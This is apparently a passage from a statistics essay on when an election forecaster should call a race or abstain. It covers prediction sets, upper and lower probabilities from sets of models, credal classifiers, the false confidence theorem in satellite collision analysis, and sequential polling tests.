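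Romano and colleagues describe the same procedure in reverse, adding outcomes from most to least likely until their total probability reaches 1 − α. In their example, three outcomes have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At an error level of 10%, the list needs the first two, which total 90%. At an error level of 50%, the first is enough.

No shorter list would reach 95%. In the six-candidate race, the four most likely candidates have a total probability of 92%, and no other four have a higher total. The same reasoning works for any number of candidates, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use it to show that the method gives the shortest list that meets the limit in every single case.

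Under this remedy, the forecaster can call the race for the favourite only if the other candidates have a combined chance of α or less. At α = 5%, the favourite needs at least a 95% chance. In a two-candidate race, this test gives the same answer as Crane and Martin's original rule. Chow's method also gives a 95% threshold when a wrong call is 20 times as bad as an abstention.

Another fix would be to divide α among the candidates who might be dropped, giving each of five rivals a threshold of 1%. This keeps the total within 5% but leaves some of it unused. If the favourite has a 96% chance, one rival has 3% and the other four have 0.25% each, the rival with 3% is above the threshold and stays on the list, so the forecaster abstains. Under the remedy, she adds up the rivals' chances, gets 4%, and makes the call.

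Romano and colleagues tested the difference on simulated data with ten possible answers, designed so that a good average could hide groups of cases where the lists often missed the right answer. They allowed an error level of 10%. Even with the true probabilities, lists based on a common cutoff contained the right answer significantly less than 90% of the time in the worst group. Lists based on cumulative totals reached 90% in the worst group but were slightly longer.

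Using the same cutoff for every race still makes sense when the goal is to limit the average length of the lists. *Confidence sets with expected sizes for Multiclass Classification* (2016) fixes that average in advance and finds that the best lists include each outcome whose probability is large enough. It relates this result to earlier work on abstention in two-way decisions, including Chow's. In two-candidate races, if no list is empty, an average length of 1.2 names means calling 80% of races and abstaining in the rest. Limiting the average length therefore guarantees that a minimum share of races is called, but it does not limit the chance of error in any one race.

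Romano and colleagues also describe a randomised version that uses the whole error allowance in every race. A forecaster who wants people to act on her calls should use the non-randomised version and leave any remaining allowance unused. In a race with a 72% favourite and an α of 5%, randomising would have her call the race for the favourite about 18% of the time, because 18% of 28% is 5%. Her chance of a wrong prediction is 5% before she draws the random number, but 28% once she has made the call. With a 98% favourite, the same procedure would leave the list empty about 3% of the time.

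### When the model is overconfident

All these limits hold under the forecaster's model, because every probability in the proofs comes from P. Romano and colleagues write that replacing the true probabilities with estimates would give predictions "lacking any statistical guarantees", because the estimates may be poor.

The polling example shows how large the damage can be. Suppose the true value of λ is 10 but the forecaster uses 20, and so thinks polls are twice as accurate as they are. She calls 71% of races and expects to be wrong in 0.5% of all races. In fact she is wrong in 4.0% of all races and 5.7% of her calls, and her closest calls fail 19% of the time instead of 5%. Her overall error rate stays under 5% only because the rate she expected was so far below that limit.

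If she uses 100 instead, she no longer has that room. She calls 94% of races. She expects to make a wrong call in 0.1% of all races, but makes one in 11%. At the threshold, the candidate she has ruled out has a 43% chance of winning.

The opposite mistake is much less dangerous. If the true λ is 20 and she uses 10, she calls only 41% of races and makes a wrong call in about 0.03% of all races. She withholds many calls she could safely have made, but her error rate stays within the limit.

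Past results don't always reveal an overconfident model. Before the 2016 vote, Wang looked at the previous six presidential elections and found a typical error of only 0.6 points in his measure of the lead. He also used a distribution that allows for unusually large errors. He later put the common polling error of 2016 at about two points. He said the figure of less than one point was left over from a script he had set up in May and neglected to revisit, and that it hadn't seemed like the critical assumption at the time.

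The Huffington Post's 98% forecast also left out information that favored the Republicans, such as the modest economic growth and the Democrats' two terms in the White House, which some other models used. In its post-mortem, HuffPost called this omission "a deliberate choice I made to trust the polls". It also said that its stricter standards for pollsters may have excluded polls that mattered.

The threshold rule would not have alerted either forecaster, because it takes the model's probabilities as given. Overconfidence even looks like an improvement by the model's own figures. The forecaster who wrongly uses a λ of 100 can report more than twice as many calls as one who correctly uses 10, with about a ninth of the expected errors.

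## A rule for use when several models are defensible

A threshold on one model's probabilities gives little protection against a wrong call if the model is overconfident. Crane and Martin propose using every model the forecaster considers reasonable, and ruling out a candidate only if all of them give that candidate a small chance of winning.

A model's percentages describe the chance of each outcome if the model is right, but they don't account for doubt about whether it is. Crane and Martin give the example of an urn with 50 blue balls and 50 red ones. Someone who doesn't know the mix, and assumes one blue ball and 99 red, will give blue a 1% chance on the next draw, although blue is as likely as red. Her arithmetic is correct, but a reader who sees only the 1% cannot tell that she didn't know the mix.

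Forecasters often know how much their answer depends on the model. On 24 October 2016, Silver gave Clinton an 85% chance of winning and discussed how changing certain assumptions would raise it to between 90% and 99.8%. Crane and Martin complain that his published estimate did not reflect this uncertainty.

### Upper and lower probability

The upper probability of an outcome is the highest probability that any model in the set gives it, and the lower probability is the lowest. With x for the polls and π_x(y) for one model's probability of outcome y, as before,

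U_x(y) = the maximum of π_x(y) over all models in the set,

L_x(y) = the minimum of π_x(y) over all models in the set.

On Silver's figures, Trump's lower probability was 0.2% and his upper probability 15%, while Clinton's were 85% and 99.8%. In a two-candidate race, one candidate's upper probability is 100% minus the other's lower probability. The two upper probabilities add up to 114.8%. Because upper probabilities need not add up to 100%, Crane and Martin call them plausibilities instead of probabilities.

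Crane and Martin borrow the idea of an upper probability from the statistician Arthur Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, along with his name for the gap between the two bounds, "don't know". In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*, Dempster (2007) gives any statement a probability for, a probability against and a probability of "don't know", which add up to 1. For the statement that Clinton will win, Silver's range gives 85% for, 0.2% against and 14.8% "don't know". Dempster warns that his bounds do not imply a true probability somewhere between them. Crane and Martin's bounds, however, come from a set of candidate models, and their guarantee depends on the truth being among those models.

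The new prediction set keeps every outcome whose upper probability is above α:

{y : U_x(y) > α}.

At a 5% error level, Trump's 15% keeps him on the list, so the forecaster abstains. She would also have abstained using only Silver's published figure, because he had published the most cautious of his models. If he had published the 99.8% figure instead, she would have called the race for Clinton under the single-model rule. Using the full set of models would have prevented that call.

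### Why its errors are limited

Crane and Martin state the guarantee as Proposition 3 and leave out the proof, which is short. Suppose α is small enough for the single-model rule to be valid under each model in the set, and pick any one of those models, P. The upper probability of an outcome is at least as high as the probability P gives it. So if the upper probability is α or less, P's probability is too, and a forecaster who trusted P alone would also have dropped that outcome. She can therefore miss the winner with the set only when she would have missed it with P:

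P(U_X(Y) ≤ α) ≤ P(π_X(Y) ≤ α) ≤ α.

P could be any model in the set, so the limit holds under all of them, including the true one if the set contains it. In a two-candidate race, any α below one half is small enough. Each call also has at most an α chance of being wrong, whichever model in the set is right.

The guarantee fails if every model in the set understates the trailing candidate's chance. In the polling example, λ stood for how accurate polls are. Suppose the forecaster considers every λ from 20 to 100 when the true value is 10. The trailing candidate's chance is highest when λ is lowest, so the forecaster makes the same calls as the earlier one who wrongly trusted a λ of 20, whose closest calls failed far more than 5% of the time. The set doesn't have to contain the true value, though. If the forecaster considers only 20 and 100 and the true value is 37, the trailing candidate's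 real chance lies between the two estimates and the limit holds.

With more than two candidates, the forecaster must again limit the combined probability of the group she drops, but now under every model. Suppose one model gives two outsiders 4% and 1%, and another gives them 1% and 4%. Both models give the pair a combined 5%, so she can drop both at a 5% error level. Adding their upper probabilities, 4% each, would overstate the total as 8%. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) uses this construction for neural networks. The goal is the shortest list whose total probability reaches the required level under every distribution in the set, and the guarantee extends to the true distribution on the same condition as in Proposition 3.

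### People who do not answer the poll

Crane and Martin give the example of a poll of 1,000 people in which 475 support Clinton, 425 support Trump and 100 do not respond. Analysts commonly assume that the nonrespondents would have split like the respondents, an assumption statisticians call missing at random. Crane and Martin see no justification for it here. The 100 nonrespondents already differ from the other 900 in not answering, so their preferences may differ as well.

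The forecaster can instead consider every possible split. At one extreme, all 100 support Clinton, and Trump's share is 42.5%. At the other, all 100 support Trump, as they would under the theory of a "hidden" Trump vote, and his share is 52.5%. The third column of the table shows the result of the earlier formula for each share with λ = 10, and the last column shows it with λ = 100.

| Assumption about the 100 silent people | Trump's share | Trump's chance, λ = 10 | Trump's chance, λ = 100 |
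|---|---|---|---|
| All support Clinton | 42.5% | 32.1% | 0.06% |
| They split like the other 900 | 47.2% | 43.0% | 5.9% |
| All support Trump | 52.5% | 56.2% | 92.4% |

With λ at 10, Trump's lower and upper probabilities are 32.1% and 56.2%, and Clinton's are 43.8% and 67.9%. The two lower probabilities leave 24.1% as "don't know". A forecaster who ignored the silent people would report 57.0% for Clinton and 43.0% for Trump, and readers would think Clinton had a modest but definite advantage.

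Crane and Martin also explain the bounds in terms of bets. The forecaster would pay up to 32 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Trump wins, because at that price the bet is acceptable under every model in the set. If the ticket cost between 32 and 56 cents, she would not bet on either candidate.

The example is less persuasive as an argument for abstaining. With λ at 10, the forecaster abstains whatever she assumes about the silent people, since neither candidate's chance is near 5%. Such a low λ already allows for very large polling errors, presumably including nonresponse, so adding the two extremes partly counts the same error twice. A forecaster who deals with nonresponse separately should use a steeper curve for the remaining errors. With λ at 100, her assumption matters much more. If she ignores the silent people, Trump has a 5.9% chance, and she would call the race for Clinton at an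 error level of 6%. If she considers both extremes, his upper probability is 92.4% and almost everything is "don't know".

### The highest probability or the average

Averaging is a more familiar way to combine models than taking the maximum. The four forecasts from Election Day 2016 gave Trump a 28%, 15%, 2% and 1% chance of winning, so his average chance was 11.5% and his upper probability was 28%. At a 15% error level, a forecaster who used the average would have called the race for Clinton, while one who used the maximum would have abstained. At a 5% error level, both would have abstained.

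An average is the right number if the weights are right. If each of the four models was equally likely to be the true one, the call for Clinton had an 11.5% chance of being wrong, within the 15% limit. But if FiveThirtyEight's model was the true one, the chance was 28%, nearly twice the limit. A forecaster needs no weights to use the maximum, but to average, she has to say how likely each model is to be right, and a handful of past elections give her little basis for doing so.

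Extra models also affect the two methods differently. Suppose seven new forecasters had copied Princeton's method and its 1%. Trump's average would have fallen to 4.8%, low enough for a call at the 5% level, although nobody had learned anything new about the race. His upper probability would still have been 28%. But with the maximum, a single eccentric model that gives Trump a 40% chance is enough to block a call, however many sound models give him a much lower one. Anyone using the maximum therefore needs to choose carefully which models to include.

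### Choosing the set

A sensible first step is to list the assumptions that the data cannot settle and give each one a range. The forecaster should fix the ranges before the polls arrive, since otherwise she can narrow them until she gets the call she wants.

Even a small set of models can change the decision. Princeton's two probabilities for Clinton, 99% and a more cautious 93%, give Trump an upper probability of 7%, so Wang would have abstained at the 5% level without using anyone else's model. Including the two-point polling error he estimated afterwards would have raised Trump's upper probability to 32%, but polling errors in previous elections had been small, so he had little reason to include one that large before the vote.

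If a pollster assumes nothing about the people who didn't answer, the range of possible results is usually too wide to be useful. For example, if a pollster approaches 50,000 people and 1,000 answer, 470 of them for Trump, his share of the 50,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) consider response rates this low a particularly worrying source of error in election polls. They propose that pollsters report a total margin of error, which combines sampling error with the worst nonsampling error that could have occurred. They also extend the method to pollsters who know enough about nonrespondents to bound their preferences.

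Such bounds can let a forecaster make many calls that would otherwise be withheld. In the poll with 100 silent people, with λ at 100 and a 5% error level, a forecaster who ignored the silent people would call the race for Clinton if she led by 477 to 423. If all the silent people could support Trump, she would need to lead by 530 to 370. If the forecaster can defend the claim that Trump has between 40% and 60% of the silent people, a lead of 490 to 410 is enough.

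The same trade-off applies to λ. The lowest value in the range determines which races the forecaster can call. In the polling example, widening the range from 50–100 to 10–100 cuts her call rate from 88% to 41%. She should therefore spend most of her effort choosing the lowest value.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to automate the choice. *probly* (2026), a software library, trains the same kind of network ten times with different random starting points and takes the lowest and highest probability of each answer. This is easy to do, but ten networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, just as four election forecasts can if they rely on the same polls. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) includes the models that make the data probable enough, with a threshold that controls how wide the set is. This works best when there are enough data to tell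 good models from bad ones, which presidential elections don't provide.

So choosing the set is still a matter of judgment, as choosing a single model is. But Crane and Martin point out that with a set, the forecaster must at least state which models she considered, whereas in standard practice analysts try several and report the results of one. This is an advantage because a reader who thinks a model is missing can work out what it implies. If that model gives the excluded candidate a chance of α or less, the call stands, and if not, the reader and the forecaster can argue about whether the model is defensible. Stating an assumption doesn't make it cautious enough, however, and Wang's guess at the polling error wasn't, even though he had been open about it before the vote.

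### Credal classification

Machine-learning researchers were building classifiers on sets of models long before 2016. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the idea to the theory of imprecise probabilities, which represents knowledge by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Zaffalon (2001), in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, showed how to learn such a classifier from small or incomplete samples. The naive credal classifier extends naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features of a case as independent within each class, by updating many sets of prior probabilities with the data instead of one.

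The classifier then returns every class that no other class beats, where one class beats another if it is more probable under all the models. With two classes, it abstains if the range of probabilities for either class includes 50%. In the nonresponse example with λ at 10, Trump's range runs from 32.1% to 56.2%, so the classifier would return both candidates. Given the four Election Day forecasts, it would call the race for Clinton, since she was the favourite in all of them. The rule requires only that the models agree on a favourite. It would call the race for a candidate with a 51% chance under every model, so unlike Crane and Martin's rule, it does not limit the error rate.

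The credal classifier is good at finding cases where a single model is unreliable. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, tested it on 18 public data sets, training on half of each and testing on the other half. They deleted 5% of the feature values at random and repeated this 100 times. The credal classifier named a single class in 91% of cases. Ordinary naive Bayes was right 83% of the time in those cases and 48% of the time in the rest.

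A threshold on naive Bayes's own probabilities would have missed some of the cases where the credal classifier abstained. On one two-class data set with only 67 training examples, the credal classifier always abstained when naive Bayes gave its answer a probability below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than chance in those cases. But the credal classifier also abstained in some cases where naive Bayes gave its answer more than 85%, and naive Bayes's accuracy was poor there too.

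Corani and Zaffalon also tested a second version with a very wide set, in which the missing values could be anything, in both the training data and the new cases. The share of cases with a single answer fell from 91% to 33%. Naive Bayes was right in 92% of the cases with a single answer, but also in 74% of the cases where the classifier now abstained, so many abstentions were unnecessary. They recommend assuming that values are missing at random wherever there is good reason to.

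In *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, Corani and Mignatti (2014) compared the same kind of rule with averaging. They predicted where Alpine marmots dig burrows in an Italian valley, using 9,429 plots, fewer than 5% of which had a burrow. Including or leaving out each of six features, such as altitude and slope, gave 64 possible models. The average weighted the models by their prior probabilities and how well they fitted the data. The credal version allowed a range of priors and abstained if the favoured answer changed within that range. It abstained on 2% to 8% of plots. The average was right about 60% of the time on those plots and more than 90% elsewhere.

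A much wider set of priors led to many more abstentions. Corani and Mignatti then asked three experts how likely each feature was to matter and set the ranges to cover all their answers. These narrower ranges greatly reduced the number of abstentions, mainly by removing the least useful ones. On the plots where the classifier still abstained, the average was again right only about 60% of the time.

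### Abstaining for lack of data

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) distinguishes more sharply between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and the paper's predictor abstains only when that uncertainty is large.

They measure that part by regret, the extra loss the forecaster expects because she has to learn from limited data instead of knowing the true model. She gives each possible model a weight based on the data. If every wrong answer costs the same, then

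regret = (the favourite's chance under each model, averaged over the models) − (the favourite's chance under the averaged model).

The favourite in the first term can differ from model to model. The forecaster assigns a loss δ to abstaining and predicts if the regret is at most δ. This minimises her expected loss, because in each case she chooses the smaller of the regret, which is her loss if she predicts, and δ, which is her loss if she abstains.

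In the nonresponse example, the two extremes get equal weight and λ stays at 10. Clinton is the favourite in one model with 67.9% and Trump in the other with 56.2%, so the favourite's probability averages 62.1%. In the averaged model, Clinton is the favourite with 55.9%. The regret is the difference, about 6.2 percentage points, which is how much more often the forecaster could name the winner if she knew which extreme was true. For the four Election Day forecasts, the regret is zero because Clinton is the favourite in all of them, so knowing which was right would not change the predicted winner. The predictor would have called the race for Clinton at any δ.

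It would also name a winner in a race that every model puts at 50-50, because more data would not improve the prediction. Regret is therefore a poor guide to whether a call is safe. It could help a forecaster who has already chosen to abstain decide whether to pay for more polls.

Franc and Paplham tested the method on simulated data, predicting a number from a curve with random noise. They compared it with a predictor that abstains when total uncertainty is high and one that relies on a single best-fitting model. Over 3,000 trials, the method had the lowest regret on the cases it answered, averaged over all possible call rates, at every size of training set. With little data, it did about as well as the predictor using total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty was then epistemic. These results confirm the theory but are not strong evidence of practical value, since the scoring used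 the quantity the method minimises and the simulation used the kind of curve the method assumed. Franc and Paplham describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

Regret is harder to measure on real data, because nobody knows the true probabilities needed to calculate it. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used data sets in which many people had labelled each image, about fifty per image in one of them, and treated the shares of their answers as the true probabilities. They proved that a forecaster who wants to limit both her error among calls and her regret should rank cases by a weighted sum of the two kinds of uncertainty. They then tested fourteen existing methods of estimating both kinds. On most of the data sets, ranking cases by total uncertainty or by regret gave similar results. On two where the results clearly differed, combining a method's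 two estimates typically brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible ranking than using the better estimate alone.

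## Limits that hold whatever the true state of the race

The 0.9% error rate in Crane and Martin's polling example is an average over all kinds of races, many of them landslides that almost any rule calls correctly. A stricter limit has to hold at every level of support, including those where a wrong call is most likely.

A limit on the average chance of a wrong call can be much weaker than one that holds at every level of support. Suppose a forecaster polls 1,000 randomly chosen voters and always names the candidate who leads the poll. If every level of support is equally likely beforehand, she names the wrong candidate in about 1.3% of races, well within a 5% limit on the average. But if Trump's true support is 50.1%, Clinton will lead the poll nearly half the time, and the forecaster will be wrong whenever she does. People mostly want forecasts of close races, so the average is of little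 use to them. The forecaster could average over a more realistic mix of races, but then she would have to know how close elections tend to be. She doesn't need to know this if her limit holds at every level of support.

### Three answers from one poll

Jones and Tukey (2000), in *A sensible formulation of the significance test*, proposed a rule with three possible conclusions. In an election, the conclusions are that A is ahead or that B is ahead, which are both calls, or that the direction is not yet determined, which is an abstention.

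The rule measures a lead in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of random sampling error. For a poll of 1,000 in a close race, the standard error of a candidate's share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. Under an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, a forecaster calls the race when the leader's share is more than 1.96 standard errors above 50%. If the electorate is evenly split, this happens 5% of the time, 2.5% for each candidate.

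If Trump is slightly ahead, only a call for Clinton would be wrong. A poll that strongly favours her is less likely than it would be in a tie, so the chance of a wrong call is below 2.5%, and it falls further as his lead grows. By the same reasoning, a two-sided test at any level α carries at most an α/2 chance of calling the race for the trailing candidate.

An exact tie is the only case in which a call in either direction would be wrong, and Jones and Tukey consider that hypothesis unrealistic. A forecaster who agrees, and who accepts a 5% chance of naming the wrong leader, can lower the threshold from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors and detect more real leads. If Trump leads 52% to 48%, a poll of 1,000 has a 24% chance of producing a correct call at the higher threshold and a 35% chance at the lower one.

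In the earlier poll, 470 of 1,000 respondents supported Trump. His share was three points below 50%, or about 1.9 standard errors of 1.58 points each. With a 2.5% limit on the chance of naming the wrong leader, the forecaster needs a gap of 1.96 standard errors, so she abstains. With a 5% limit she needs 1.645, so she calls the race for Clinton. Crane and Martin's logistic model gave Clinton a 57% chance on the same poll because it allowed for far more than sampling error.

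The limit applies to the overall error rate, so it doesn't make each call 95% or 97.5% certain. In 100 races that are practically tied, a forecaster with a 2.5% limit can expect to make about five calls, and about half of them will be wrong.

### Verifying the leader in a crowded field

In a race with many candidates, a forecaster can test whether the poll's leader is really ahead by applying a two-sided test to the leader and the runner-up and ignoring everyone else. Hung and Fithian (2016) proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* that the test doesn't need to be stricter when there are more candidates, even though the forecaster chooses whom to test after seeing the poll and the leader may be ahead partly by luck.

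Hung and Fithian's example is a Quinnipiac University poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, dated 1 February 2016, the day of the state's presidential caucuses. Trump had 31%, Ted Cruz 24% and Marco Rubio 17%. About 276 respondents chose Trump and 214 chose Cruz. If the two were equally popular, each of those 490 people would be as likely to choose one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.6% of the time. This probability, the test's p-value, is well below 5%, so Hung and Fithian conclude that Trump really was ahead. Continuing down the list, they also confirm Cruz in second place, Rubio in third and Ben Carson in fourth, and stop at a tie for fifth.

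To see why one comparison is enough, suppose that Cruz was really the most popular candidate but Trump led the poll. To call the race for Trump, the forecaster has to reject the possibility that any rival is at least as popular as he is. Hung and Fithian show that the comparison with the runner-up always has the largest p-value, so if Trump passes that test he would pass the others too. She must also allow for having picked Trump because he led. She does this by considering only polls in which he beats the runner-up, which are half of all polls if the two are tied. Halving the possibilities doubles the one-sided p-value, which makes it the same as the two-sided one. A wrong leader therefore gets a call with a probability of at most α, and so

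chance of a wrong call ≤ α × chance that the wrong candidate leads the poll.

With two candidates, the wrong one leads at most half the time, so the chance of a wrong call is at most α/2, as before. With n candidates, a wrong one can lead up to (n − 1)/n of the time, so in a crowded race the limit is close to α. The Iowa poll had 13 possible answers, so a forecaster would have to set α at about 2.7% instead of 5% to keep the chance of a wrong call within 2.5%. Trump's lead passes the test at either level.

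An older method sets its threshold for the worst case, in which two candidates share the whole vote. Hung and Fithian's threshold depends only on how many respondents chose the top two, so it is lower when many candidates divide the vote. With 50 respondents and ten candidates, one of whom has 30% support while the others split the rest equally, their test identifies the leader about 30% of the time and the older method about 10%.

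*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives a simpler derivation and shows that the original method mishandles ties. Sood also finds that a one-sided test is enough in a two-way comparison if the forecaster claims only that the leader is at least as popular as the other candidate. The same reasoning justifies Jones and Tukey's lower threshold, because the weaker claim differs from the stronger one only in an exact tie.

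Cruz won the caucuses. Hung and Fithian had assumed, for simplicity, that the poll was a random sample of Iowa Republicans, and their test does not account for last-minute changes of mind or for who turns out.

### When worse data look more reassuring

A forecaster can also calculate the probability that a candidate is ahead by combining the poll data with a flat prior, which treats every level of support as equally likely before the poll. For a single two-candidate race, this gives nearly the same answer as a one-sided test. For other questions, the answers can differ so much that a 5% limit becomes meaningless. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) found this problem in calculations of whether satellites will collide, in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*.

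Two satellites collide if they pass within a distance R of each other, where R is their combined radius. Suppose the tracking data point to a direct hit, the most alarming result possible, and the tracking error has standard deviation σ in each of the two directions that matter. With a flat prior, the probability of a collision is

1 − e^(−R²/(2σ²)).

| Tracking error (σ) | Computed chance of collision when the data point to a direct hit |
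|---|---|
| Half the combined radius | 86% |
| Equal to the combined radius | 39% |
| 10 times the combined radius | 0.5% |
| 71 times the combined radius | 0.01% |

Once the tracking error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed chance of a miss is at least 99.5%, whatever the tracking result. An operator who gives the all-clear at 95% would therefore always give it, even when the satellites were about to collide. The overall error rate might still be low because few satellites collide, but it would be 100% when a collision was coming. According to *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024), NASA considers action when the probability of collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the tracking error were more than 71 times the combined radius, no data could produce a probability that high.

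Balch, Martin and Ferson call this false confidence, and their theorem applies well beyond satellites. *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) explains the proof, which starts by drawing a small interval around the true value. A method that spreads its probability over a range of values can give only a little to a small enough interval, so it will almost always give a high probability to the false claim that the true value lies outside it.

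Whether an election forecaster should worry about false confidence depends on the claim she wants to make. Martin (2024) notes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that linear claims are safe. "Clinton is ahead of Trump" is a linear claim. He proves that false confidence affects claims that exclude only a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. "The satellites will miss" is such a claim, because it excludes only a disc around the point of impact.

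The claim "Clinton will carry at least one of Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania" is wrong only if Trump wins all three. Suppose he is barely ahead in each, and a forecaster has a separate random poll from each state. Using flat priors, she calculates his chance of winning each state and multiplies the three to get the probability of a sweep. If she makes the claim whenever that probability is 5% or less, she will be wrong to make it about 42% of the time. She can limit the chance of a wrong call to 5% by making the claim only if Clinton's lead in at least one state passes a one-sided test at a third of 5%.

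### The dispute over false confidence

One objection is that the theorem is trivial. In the discussion under *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on an internet forum, a commenter compares the proof to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) adds that the theorem's false claim is of no interest, since nobody knows the true value around which to draw the interval. Martin concedes that the existence of such claims is in a sense "obvious". The satellite example is a better argument than the theorem, because the satellites' size determines the claim before there are any data. A forecaster might well choose the claim about the three states in advance too.

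The same commenter sees nothing wrong with a low collision probability when the data are poor. Few pairs of satellites ever collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about two of them should expect a miss. Another commenter replies that a 99.9% chance of safety can come from a precise measurement of a wide miss or from a measurement too poor to be informative, and that only the first is reassuring. Both points are correct, because poor data may leave the probability of a collision low without providing any evidence that this particular pair is safe.

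Other critics blame the flat prior. In *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman, who uses Bayesian methods himself, considers an estimate one standard error above zero. With a flat prior, the true value has an 84% chance of being positive, which amounts to offering 5-to-1 odds on a result that could easily be noise. He argues in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that real prior information would usually produce weaker and more plausible conclusions. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman find that the standard collision calculation implicitly makes the same assumption by treating every possible miss as equally likely. They think this is a defensible way to describe ignorance, but doubt that it reliably predicts how often satellites will collide.

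*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) uses a scale that looks like probability but must match long-run frequencies. In its example, two satellites have a combined radius of 2 and will pass 1.99 apart, so they will just collide. The data put them 5 apart, with a tracking error of 2.5. A flat prior gives a collision about a 5% chance, while the paper's method gives it 22% confidence. Over many repetitions, that method wrongly gives more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time.

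Martin answers in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) that any prior will favour some false claims. He would no longer require the support for a claim and for its opposite to add up to 100%, and Crane and Martin also drop this requirement by using upper and lower probabilities. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* disputes that the theorem applies to Cunen and colleagues' method, which can assign nonzero confidence to a single value.

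Much of this disagreement is about which error rate to limit. A prior that matched the true frequency of collisions would control the average error rate. That may be enough for someone insuring thousands of satellites, but the chance of error could still be high for the rare pair on a collision course.

To protect that pair, Balch, Martin and Ferson suggest drawing a region around each satellite, with a probability of at most α that the region fails to contain it, and moving a satellite whenever the two regions overlap. If the satellites collide when the regions don't overlap, at least one region must have missed its satellite, so the probability of such a collision is at most 2α. Hejduk and Snow object that operators would burn fuel and interrupt missions when nobody had established that the risk of a collision was high. They add that about 92% of the objects in low orbit that could disable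 a satellite are too small to track, so operators already accept a great deal of risk.

An election forecaster has an easier choice because she can abstain when her data are poor. Under the three-way rule, noisier polls lead to fewer calls, and her limit on the chance of a wrong call still holds.

### Looking at the data more than once

The limits so far assume that the forecaster tests her data once. Suppose she interviews 1,000 new voters every night for ten nights, tests all the responses collected so far each time, and makes a call the first time the lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In a race that is practically tied, a single test has a 2.5% chance of naming the wrong leader. Over ten nights, the chance is almost 10%. If she continues indefinitely, it approaches 50%, because the lead in her data will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

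If she knows she will look ten times, she can divide the limit by ten and allow 0.25% per night, which raises the threshold to about 2.81 standard errors. But she may not know how often she will look.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets a forecaster check the results after every interview. She compares two possibilities, for example that Trump has 52% support and that Clinton has 52% support. Each Trump supporter she interviews multiplies the odds in favour of the first possibility by 52/48, and each Clinton supporter divides them by 52/48. To limit the chance of error to 2.5%, she stops when the odds reach 0.975/0.025, or 39 to 1, in either direction. Since (52/48)^46 is about 40, she calls the race for the first candidate to lead by 46 respondents.

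If Trump's true support is 52%, the pollster wrongly names Clinton about 2.5% of the time and needs about 1,090 interviews on average. A fixed-size poll that always named its leader would need about 2,400 interviews for the same error rate. But Wald's limit on wrong calls applies only if the true lead is at least four points, the size she assumed. If Trump has 50.1%, she still waits for a lead of 46 respondents and then names Clinton about 45% of the time.

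A confidence sequence removes this weakness. It is a range for a candidate's support that the forecaster updates after every interview, with, say, a 95% chance of never excluding the true value. She calls the race once the range excludes 50%.

One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a tie at fair odds. In a tied race his expected fortune is always $1, so he has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long he plays. Suppose he divides his dollar evenly among all possible levels of support for Trump. After n interviews, s of them with Trump supporters, he has

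2^n / ((n + 1) × C(n, s)) dollars,

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s people out of n. The forecaster makes a call if this ever reaches $20. In a tie, she does so at most 5% of the time, split evenly between the candidates. If one of them is really ahead, she names the other at most 2.5% of the time.

With 470 Trump supporters out of 1,000, the gambler has only 24 cents. Being able to look at any time roughly doubles the lead she needs to call the race.

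| Respondents so far | Lead needed with a single look | Lead needed with unlimited looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 11.2 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |

### The final national polls of 2000

All these thresholds allow only for sampling error. Schilling (2001), in *The 2000 Presidential Election*, lists fourteen final national polls of the race between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Bush led in twelve, Gore in one, and one was tied. The news media described the race as "too close to call", which Schilling takes to mean that the lead was smaller than its margin of error. That margin is about twice the one pollsters publish for a single candidate's share, because a respondent who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two. For most of these polls, the margin of error for the lead was around six points.

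By this standard, only two polls would have justified a call. The Christian Science Monitor's poll had Bush ahead by 48% to 42%, and Hotline Bullseye had him ahead by 47% to 40%. Gore won slightly more votes nationwide, although Bush became president after the dispute over Florida. Jones and Tukey's lower threshold would have justified calling the popular vote for Bush from two more polls, one by CBS and The New York Times and one by Voter.com.

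Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely explanation. Even in an exact tie, fourteen random samples would produce four or more such calls for Bush only about 0.4% of the time. Combining the polls makes the problem worse. Their 16,753 respondents together put Bush ahead by about 3.0 points, with a standard error of 0.73 points. That lead is about four standard errors, just enough for a call even at the stricter threshold for unlimited looks.

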